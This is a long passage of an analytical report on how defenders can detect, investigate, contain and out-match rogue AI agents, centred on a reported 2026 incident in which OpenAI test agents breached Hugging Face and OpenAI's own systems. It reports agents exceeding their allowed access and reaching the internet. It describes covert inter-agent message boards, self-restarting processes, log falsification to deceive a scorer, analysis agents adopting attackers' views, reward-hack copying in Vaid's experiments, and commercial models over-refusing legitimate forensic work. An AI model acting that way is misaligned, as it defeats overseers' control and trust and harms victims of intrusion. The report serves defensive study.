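The warning was slow to reach anyone who could act on it. Hatagale writes that the software combined the signals correctly but didn't raise the alert's priority, so the alert never paged the on-call staff. In noze's version, several tools produced signals but nothing combined them during the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure fits Hatagale's version better, since it says correlating signals flagged the compromise. In both versions, the alert's priority was too low.

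The effect of this delay is hard to measure, because neither Hatagale nor noze gives the time of the alert. But based on the timetable, if responders had cut off access by Saturday evening, the agents would not have gained administrator rights over several clusters, and even on Sunday evening responders could still have protected the source code. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert pages someone within minutes, "any day of the week". The weekend therefore probably mattered, and a more capable model would not have helped if its alert had waited in the same queue.

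Hugging Face was quick by ordinary standards. It shut the agents out after 58 hours, while the median company takes 10 days just to detect an intrusion, according to figures cited by Air and colleagues. But the agents had gained administrator rights within 18 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) describes a faster attack, which could have started and finished overnight. In under 10 hours, a human attacker used AI agents to do what investigators at Palo Alto Networks estimated would normally take about two weeks.

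Detection works better when people are ready to respond. TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam* describes a North Korean operative who used a stolen identity to get a remote job at Exabeam, a security company, in 2025. On his first day, his username matched an entry in a database of known threats, and staff isolated his laptop. Exabeam's AI agent then collected scattered alerts about him, including a download from a malicious site and an attempt to connect to an outside network. Taking into account his role and that he was a new employee, it concluded that the alerts fitted the early stages of an insider attack. It recommended next steps, but staff made the decisions. The account is Exabeam's description of its own product, and staff already knew whom to watch from the database match.

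OpenAI was in a much better position than Hugging Face to notice the attack, because the agents were running on its own computers. It had several warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool reported that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
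- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the routes it knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.
- At six minutes past midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Nobody at OpenAI noticed.

The alert that finally led to a full response came at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, nine days after it began and a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

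OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring tools had raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, but staff treated them as problems with one test run or one server. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered.

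OpenAI now uses AI models to read its agents' written reasoning as they work. The company says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might write less of it down.

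### Investigation

Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had taken, so it recovered logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. The logs contained more than 17,000 events, most of them failed attempts. According to Hatagale, only 56 actions, or about 0.3% of the total, moved data out.

Hugging Face first gave the material to leading commercial models through their developers' online services. Both noze and Hatagale identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models refused much of the work because an investigator has to submit the attacker's real commands and malicious code, and the safety filters could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone preparing one. The agents had not faced this obstacle because OpenAI had turned off their filters.

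Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that did poorly at keeping access to machines in Chen and colleagues' tests. GLM-5.2's weights can be downloaded, so Hugging Face could run it in-house without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

GLM-5.2 rebuilt the sequence of events, listed the credentials the agents had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. It also used a key the agents had left in their own logs to work out how they had disguised their stored data. A simple text search had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the decoded data contained. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

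Hugging Face's obstacle was getting access to a model that would do the work, and one weaker than the best available was good enough. It helped that the logs were evidence that would not change. A model investigating a past attack can try several approaches, and people can check its results, whereas a model that has to block an attack as it happens may get only one chance.

However, logs are not always reliable evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had experimented with falsifying records of their actions to deceive the test's scorer. About 7% of the transcripts they checked contained small falsifications. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of their analysis, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. An agent trying to mislead human investigators could make their work much harder.

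GLM-5.2's findings also had limits. As noze pointed out, no independent forensic team had confirmed Hugging Face's account when it was published. OpenAI's later report, which drew on its own records, agrees with that account on the main methods and on how long the agents took to spread across the clusters. But when Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it could not identify the attacker or the model involved, even though its evidence included the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which only became useful once OpenAI recognised it.

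Hugging Face says that AI allowed it to "match the adversary's speed". Its analysis did, but the agents had been collecting credentials since early Saturday. The fast investigation helped Hugging Face identify which credentials to cancel, but could not undo the copying of its source code. If an agent's goal is to steal something, such as its own weights, even an excellent investigation may come too late to prevent the theft.

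### Containment

Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and cut off network access. Smaller steps would probably not have been enough. The agents exchanged commands and results through more than a hundred temporary addresses on ordinary public websites, so they could switch to another if one stopped working. On eleven machines, they had also set up processes that restarted themselves after being deleted. Hugging Face credits AI with detecting and analysing the attack, but doesn't mention it in its list of containment measures.

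The attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, so containment also looks more effective than it was. The agents carried out 7,677 recorded actions on Saturday (about 320 an hour), 3,892 on Sunday (about 160 an hour) and 1,130 on Monday before they stopped (about 80 an hour). Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by Sunday morning, including those of every main coordinator they had identified. Hugging Face therefore faced a much smaller group, without those coordinators, by the time it cut off access. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many runs ended at once, but the pattern suggests that Hugging Face was not the cause.

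The agents also held back in ways that another attacker might not. Hatagale reports that they sent destructive commands to Hugging Face's cloud accounts only in a trial mode that changes nothing. They were looking for information about a test and had little reason to stay once Hugging Face's systems proved unhelpful, whereas an agent trying to survive would have had a reason to hide and wait. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly AI agents can break in, but weak evidence of how well defenders can contain agents that try to stay.

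OpenAI's response on 19 July shows the cost of a delay more clearly, because its report gives the time of both the alert and the response:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual activity on Artifactory |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of the machine that runs Artifactory |
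| 16:48 | An agent creates an Artifactory administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The agents did all of this in the five and a half hours between the alarm and the first attempt to stop them. OpenAI had the same models as the attackers, owned the computers and had the right to end the runs, but it did not act fast enough.

OpenAI has since set stricter rules for alerts from the models that read its agents' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and they should pause the run if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. If these rules had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff would have paused the run by about 13:00, before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a run automatically if nobody responded to an alert.

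Giving software this authority could remove most of the delay, but every false alarm would then interrupt legitimate work. An attacker might trigger false alarms on purpose to disrupt a company or persuade it to turn the system off. The decision is easier for a test run, which OpenAI can repeat, than for a service that customers depend on.

### Removal from other people's machines

Hugging Face blocked the agents' access to its systems but could not stop them from running, because they were on OpenAI's computers and Hugging Face did not know that. Its removal rate in the growth equation was therefore zero. OpenAI's evaluations continued, and six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face, the agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems.

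The two companies discovered the connection almost by chance. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, while investigating the attack on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two because of the break-in. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this as the moment when OpenAI realised it was responsible.

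OpenAI struggled to remove everything even from its own hardware, which it controlled completely. In the first hours of 20 July, its staff shut down six groups of processes that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that served as message boards and deleted 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every job that used the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running. They may have missed it because it handled little traffic. This is a small example of the problem with well-hidden copies.

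Shutting down the agents did not remove the key material and code they had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found these and used them to regain administrator rights without repeating the original break-in.

Something similar had happened after OpenAI cleaned up Artifactory in early July. OpenAI deleted the messages and closed the known routes, but the research model had been in training while the first message board existed. Within days, agents using that model built a new board by a different method. OpenAI thinks training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication. Defenders who delete an agent's files but keep using its weights may therefore see the same behaviour return.

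The agents had also used machines and accounts outside both companies. They took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public and used it as a base. They stored stolen data in an account belonging to a user of another service, which OpenAI does not name. A better model could help a defender find and document such a foothold, but the defender would usually still have no right to enter the machine, though they can ask the owner to remove the foothold.

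In this case, one company could stop every agent by ending its test. No single company could stop an agent that had copied its own weights onto machines around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a senior scientist at RAND, examines three extreme measures that could be used if such an agent posed an immediate and catastrophic threat: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. In principle, these measures could be carried out unilaterally and quickly.

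A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a vast area. The pulse could damage the machines that run hospitals, power grids and water supplies as well as those running the agent. Machines with enough shielding, or outside the affected area, could survive with the agent still on them, so stopping an agent that had spread worldwide might take many such explosions.

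Shutting down the internet would stop copies of a rogue agent from spreading or communicating, but it would not delete them. They could keep running on any machine with power and start spreading again when the connection returned. The shutdown would also stop payments, deliveries and much of the world's communication, and it would cut defenders off from one another and from any AI models they used online.

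Specialised AI tools would do the least direct damage, and they come closest to the idea of defenders using AI against AI. But to remove an agent everywhere, they would have to enter millions of machines, including some in hostile countries, without waiting for each owner's consent. Such tools would be dangerous if they malfunctioned or someone else took control of them.

These consequences are so severe that a government might hesitate until it was too late. Vermeer told Vox that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering what they would involve.

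A government would also need to know who was behind an attack. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and found that identifying the source was essential to shaping the international response. Identifying the source of the Hugging Face intrusion took nine days, even though the agents had made no serious effort to hide their origin and their developer was willing to help.

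## Whether defenders have equal models, and can trust them

Whether defenders can match a rogue agent's model depends mostly on how the developer released that model. Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download (open-weight models). Others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet (closed models). The most capable models have consistently been closed, and their developers often have newer models that they haven't released.

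| The agent runs on | Defenders who can use the same model | Who has the better model |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model | Anyone with suitable hardware | Defenders, if they pay for a newer closed model |
| A released closed model | Paying customers, within the limits of its safety filters | Neither side |
| An unreleased model inside a laboratory | Only the laboratory | The agent, against every outside defender |

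An agent trying to survive on its own could most easily use an open-weight model, because it wouldn't need to steal the weights. Defenders could run the same model, or pay for a closed one several months ahead of it. If the agent had a copy of a released closed model, defenders could buy access to the same model, but its filters might block defensive work, as Hugging Face found.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion and that GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model, so neither the investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that everyone studying the attack had to work with a different model from the one that carried out most of it.

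Developers can also release a model to only some customers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. An agent that escaped with a copy of the model would have faced defenders with an equal model at those organisations and weaker ones almost everywhere else.

### How far open-weight models trail

Some defenders have to rely on open-weight models, because closed models refuse their requests or because their logs are too sensitive to send to another company. These defenders' access lag, the time between a capability first appearing in any model and their being able to use it, is at least as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

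AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that delay at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding vulnerabilities. For each open-weight model, it then found an earlier closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two releases. It made the same comparison using average progress over ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network.

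| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None (it did worse than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

The range of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. AISI is less confident in the seven-month figure because it has few simulated networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

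A lag in months doesn't show how much the frontier improved during those months. GLM-5.2 matched the best model of February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved attacking part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

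Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap in August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's test on the same part of Chrome, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That test covered only one skill, and on a broader cyber index, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months in October 2026.

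### What a few months are worth

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, provides a rough way to convert a time lag into a capability gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, four to seven months of progress is roughly 5 to 8 points.

The conversion is only an illustration. Epoch AI compared the models directly in May 2026 and found that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points since January. The frontier had evidently been moving faster than its long-run trend, so each month of lag meant a larger gap in points.

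A general index is also a poor guide to cyber skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a model from December 2025 in overall capability but one from February 2026 in cyber capability, so judging it by overall capability alone would have underestimated its cyber skill by about two months. Cyber skill also varies by task. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% to GPT-5.5's 41% at building exploits, but 66% to GPT-5.5's 71% on a set of hacking puzzles. These tests all measure attacking, and the lag in defensive tasks such as sorting alerts or reconstructing an intrusion could be quite different.

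A Lyptus Research study, described by The Decoder, measures offensive cyber ability more directly, rating models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. That length has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models trail by about 5.7 months, so they can handle tasks roughly half as long.

Spending more can outweigh that difference. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens (short pieces of text) per task instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate. Open-weight models are also often cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Opus models they trail. A defender with an older model and a large budget might therefore keep up with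 a newer agent that has little computing power, but not with one that has stolen a lot of it.

These estimates all start from the day a developer releases a closed model. If the developer has already used it internally for three months, defenders who depend on open weights have to wait those three months as well.

### Giving defenders the model first

Developers can shorten the lag for chosen defenders by giving them a model before others. Policy researchers proposed this in 2025, calling it differential access. They suggested promoting low-risk tools to everyone, checking who uses more powerful ones, and reserving the most dangerous for a few closely vetted defenders. Defenders would need more skill and better security to get more capable models.

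Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview to organisations that build or maintain software many others depend on. A fix to that software should protect far more people than the organisation's own staff. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that it was adding about 150 more organisations, which had to meet security requirements.

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admits more people. It began in February 2026 and verifies individuals' identities automatically. In April, OpenAI extended it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical software (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). They could also apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can analyse a program without its source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its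 cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. The scheme addresses the refusals that held up Hugging Face, but only for defenders who enrolled before they needed help.

Even Z.ai, which develops open-weight models, has tried this approach. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company was limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. The model was publicly available for download by October.

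The measured results mostly concern finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The increase was not due to the new model alone. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says its engineers had also become much better at directing the models and filtering out false reports. Another defender given the same model might find far fewer vulnerabilities.

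Outside experts have questioned Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and complains that Anthropic withheld the details. After five months, the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's published lists of findings and could not make them add up to the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed. VulnCheck objects to the record-keeping but still considers such tools very valuable.

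If open-weight models are still six months behind, the schemes give defenders time to fix a lot of software. That advantage is temporary, and it shrinks if open-weight models catch up faster than defenders can make repairs. Some critics think the schemes can't achieve much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that open-weight models have overtaken the debate about restricting access, which goes too far if the six-month lag still holds.

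ORF Middle East, a think tank, points out that developers limit their most cyber-capable models to a few hundred approved organisations, but nobody can predict which organisation will be attacked next. It thinks open-weight models may be the only realistic basis for defence for most companies and governments in the near term.

### Agents can choose the weakest host

Access to a good model doesn't protect an organisation that never puts it to work. A rogue agent looking for somewhere to run can also avoid the organisations that have. Suppose the agent has a rating of 1500 and so does the average network's defence, but the defences vary, with a standard deviation of 150 points. The agent can identify the weakest network within its reach and attack that one. On these invented figures, its chance of success depends heavily on how many networks it can choose from:

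| Networks to choose from | Typical rating of the weakest | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1500 | 50% |
| 10 | About 1270 | 79% |
| 100 | About 1125 | 90% |
| 1,000 | About 1015 | 94% |

If the better-defended half of the networks gained 200 points by adopting a newer model, the average rating would rise by 100 points. The weakest network would be no stronger, so the agent would have the same chance of breaking into it. Average adoption is therefore a poor measure of protection against an agent that needs only one network to run on.

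Such an agent has fewer targets to choose from if its model is large. It needs machines with enough memory and processing power, and many of these belong to cloud companies with professional security teams. Household devices are easier targets, but the models that can run on them still made mistakes when Zhou and Freeman asked them to combine the steps of replication. As small models improve, the number of possible hosts will grow, and the weakest will probably be less well defended than the weakest today. A wide choice of targets also matters less to an agent that needs something specific. The agents in July were looking for information they thought Hugging Face held, so breaking into a poorly defended school would not have helped them.

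Patching times show how long hosts can stay vulnerable. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Many reports were recent, and some fixes may have gone uncounted, but maintainers were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to fix such a bug. That average presumably covers only the bugs already fixed, so it may rise as maintainers get to the others.

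Companies fixing their own code moved faster, using Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Opus 4.7 is less capable than Mythos Preview at this work, so the difference in speed came from the people and procedures around the model. Anthropic points out that open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a careful process of private disclosure.

A fix doesn't help users until they install it, and it can help attackers in the meantime. Firefox's developers publish changes to its source code before the updated browser reaches users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such changes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla had early access to one of the best models and used it well, yet an attacker with an open-weight model could still learn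 from its fixes. When defenders find flaws faster, users can therefore be more exposed for a while, unless updates also reach them faster.

### Defenders that share the agent's faults

A defender can match a rogue agent by using the same model, but the two may then miss the same things, or the defender's model may help the agent. Wijk and colleagues faced this problem when they investigated the July attack. The AI agents that did most of their analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

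The analysis agents made ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

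Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them, and they weren't confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading the transcripts might have made the model more likely to side with the other agents. Yet they say the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. Their experience shows that a defender can depend on a model without having a good way to check its work.

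Exposure to another agent's misconduct can change a model's behaviour. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer. It could write correct code and fail that test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

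Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see their teammates' work, 94% of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

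In one experiment, a reviewer running GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record copied it. The result is partly good news for defenders, because a model inclined to cheat could still recognise cheating almost perfectly when its job was to judge it. The greater risk may be to agents that work alongside others. If one agent in a team closing security alerts found a way to close them without investigating, the rest might copy it.

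Warnings worked much better before the record showed a cheat as accepted. After an honest agent warned its teammates in the group chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record carried no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if it showed the cheat as accepted. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents who had not seen one. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. A security team could therefore reduce the risk by starting a new session for each case and keeping unverified work out of shared records.

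Vaid's experiments show that a model that behaves well alone may behave differently after reading what other agents have done, and investigators' models have to read such records. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Copying a shortcut is also much less serious than helping an intruder, so the percentages don't predict how often a defender's model would help a rogue agent.

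### Using a different model

One remedy is to defend with a model from another developer, or with an older model that people have studied for longer. Vaid's results offer some support for this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a defender can't assume that one developer's models are always more trustworthy.

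Other models also have faults. The security company Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory during a test, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). An attacker might also plant instructions in the logs or files that a defender's model reads. None of the publicly known attacks of this kind that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, but when CAISI developed new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for less time than the closed US models did.

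Using a second developer's model helps most if it fails on different attacks from the first. If two models each miss 10% of attacks, both miss only 1% when their failures are independent, but the second adds nothing when they always miss the same attacks. Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent, because a developer can train its model on another model's output, which is called distillation. According to The Decoder, US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's technology. If he is right, Moonshot's models may share some of Claude's weaknesses.

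Switching to a different model from the agent's often widens the capability gap. Suppose a defender running the agent's own model fails completely in a fraction c of contests, through a shared blind spot or because it helps the agent, and wins half of the rest. The agent then succeeds with probability c + (1 − c)/2. A fully reliable defender rated 100 points below the agent would let it succeed 64% of the time, so switching lowers the agent's success rate only if c is above 28%. The threshold is 14% for a 50-point disadvantage and 52% for a 200-point disadvantage.

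The disadvantage may be small for a released model, because several developers sell models close to the frontier. It could be much larger for a laboratory guarding against its own unreleased model. A competitor's model or one of the laboratory's own older models might be less capable, and using a competitor's hosted model could mean sending internal logs to that competitor. The laboratory could still let the newest model do most of the analysis and have an older model or a person check a random sample. This would sacrifice less capability than replacing the newest model entirely, but the checker would need to be capable enough to recognise a misleading answer.

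## Why equal capability need not mean an even contest

If the defenders have the agent's own model and can trust it, the capability gap is zero. The outcome then depends on the offence offset b, the advantage an attacker keeps when both sides are equally capable. Nobody knows how large b is, or even whether it is positive. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), scholars of cyber conflict lean towards thinking attackers have the advantage but have reached no consensus.

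### Copying the agent's strategy

The argument for an even contest is that people with an equally able AI can do whatever a rogue AI can do with the same resources. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this idea precise in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to do with it. "Stealing" means copying. For example, if an unaligned AI can make money by trading shares, an AI that works for people can trade in the same way and pay the profits into their account.

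Christiano imagines a world where an unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and people control the other 99%. The people can be treated as 99 groups with 1% each. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each ends up with as much influence as the AI, so people as a whole keep 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

The example holds only if people can build AI that reliably does what they want. Christiano considers failure here the most important way the assumption could break down. The 99 groups must also use their resources as well as the AI uses its own, without wasting them on fighting one another, and they must care as much about the contest as the AI does. Christiano notes that the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence if it devotes all its resources to gaining influence while people devote only a tenth of theirs.

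Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and concludes that it is close enough to true to reason with, though not strictly true. Wei Dai was less convinced. In comments on the essay, he argued that an AI that defers to its users will also act on their mistakes, and that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that people could still want their AI to gather useful resources without knowing which ones would turn out to be useful.

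The assumption is about shares of influence, whereas a rogue agent either breaks into a network or doesn't. We can connect the two by assuming that the odds of winning equal the ratio of the resources each side commits. The table shows the result when the agent puts its 1% into attacking a single system. The offset here includes the effect of unequal resources.

| What the defenders bring | Agent's chance of success | Offset (b) |
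|---|---|---|
| All of their 99% | 1% | −798 |
| A tenth of it | 9% | −398 |
| A tenth of it, spread over 10 systems | 50% | About 0 |
| A tenth of it, spread over 100 systems | 91% | +402 |

The agent has a ninety-ninth of the defenders' resources in every row, yet by the last row it is clearly more likely to win. The last two rows assume that defenders must use separate resources to protect each system. If they can write one software fix and install it everywhere, spreading their effort across systems weakens their defence much less.

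Christiano also points out that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from carrying it out. Stopping an attack is more useful to defenders, since copying a break-in doesn't repair the damage. They therefore need to know whether stopping an attack is easier or harder than making one.

### What favours the attacker

Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, examine whether AI that obeys its owners could protect the world from AI capable of taking it over. They start from the "many-to-one problem", in which defenders must secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one. They extend this to whole fields of conflict in their "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in any one domain sufficient for a takeover, such as biological weapons, the defenders lose even if they succeed in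 the others.

This is closer to a definition than a theorem, since whether it holds depends on what counts as "enough". But it does identify when layers of defence fail to reinforce each other. Suppose defenders have three independent safeguards, each of which stops 80% of attacks. If an attacker has to get past all three, it succeeds 0.8% of the time. But if each safeguard guards a separate route to the same goal, an attacker that tries each route once has a 49% chance of getting through.

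Barten and Martin judge that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cyber conflict, while the balance in physical defence depends on the context. They call these estimates speculative and don't base them on measurements.

Repairs also take time. If both sides find a vulnerability on the same day, the attacker can use it as soon as it has a working exploit, but the defenders have to write a fix, test it and get it installed. If an exploit takes one day to build, a fix takes four days to write and installation takes another ten, users are exposed for 13 days. If better models then make both sides ten times faster at writing code but installation still takes ten days, exposure falls by only about a fifth, to 10.3 days.

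This is an example of a more general claim by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects on society more than the models' capabilities do. Defenders usually belong to organisations with approval procedures and maintenance schedules. A rogue agent does not have to wait for these, although it may have to wait for money or computing power.

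Defenders also have to keep legitimate services running while they look for intruders. Suppose a cloud company hosts 100,000 programs, ten of which are rogue agents, and its model classifies 99% of programs correctly. The model will probably flag all ten agents, along with about 1,000 legitimate programs. Shutting down every flagged program would cut off about a hundred legitimate ones for each agent caught, but checking them first would give the agents more time. An agent looking for a vulnerable machine can be wrong far more often, as long as nobody notices its failed attempts.

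The law limits what defenders can do as well. Barten and Martin argue that an AI under human control has to obey the law because its owners are liable for what it does. A rogue agent can steal money, hire people under false pretences and install itself on any machine it can break into. What a defensive AI could do in response would depend on who was running it:

| Operator | What the AI could do | Main limitation |
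|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few legal options on anyone else's servers |
| Police | Use wider powers against an agent that breaks the law | Must wait for a crime, and has no authority abroad |
| Army | Act in other countries under the law of war | Could start or escalate a war |
| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Could cause an escalation if discovered |

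Barten and Martin also consider an AI that takes over the functions of a state. It would have the widest powers, but it might need its own democratic mandate, and they doubt whether people would accept it.

Defenders can most easily get permission to act when the agent's owner wants it stopped, as OpenAI did in July 2026. But an owner might refuse to believe the agent is dangerous, or might want it to take power. Barten and Martin suggest that perhaps only the police could then intervene, and only once the agent had broken the law. Governments could give defensive AI more freedom, but that would also be dangerous, because a faulty or misused defender would have the same freedom.

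Finally, causing damage is often easier than preventing it. In a passage that Max Ra quotes on the AI Alignment Forum, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that out-of-control AIs would have advantages over equally capable good ones. The out-of-control AIs could steal, lie, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and they wouldn't have to coordinate people who disagree with one another.

Strategy-stealing doesn't help people against a threat they can't usefully make in return. Christiano's example is an AI that threatens to release an engineered plague. The same threat wouldn't work against the AI, because it doesn't need to breathe. But it does need electricity and working hardware, and Christiano thinks this dependence could be a greater weakness than the need to breathe.

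### What favours the defenders

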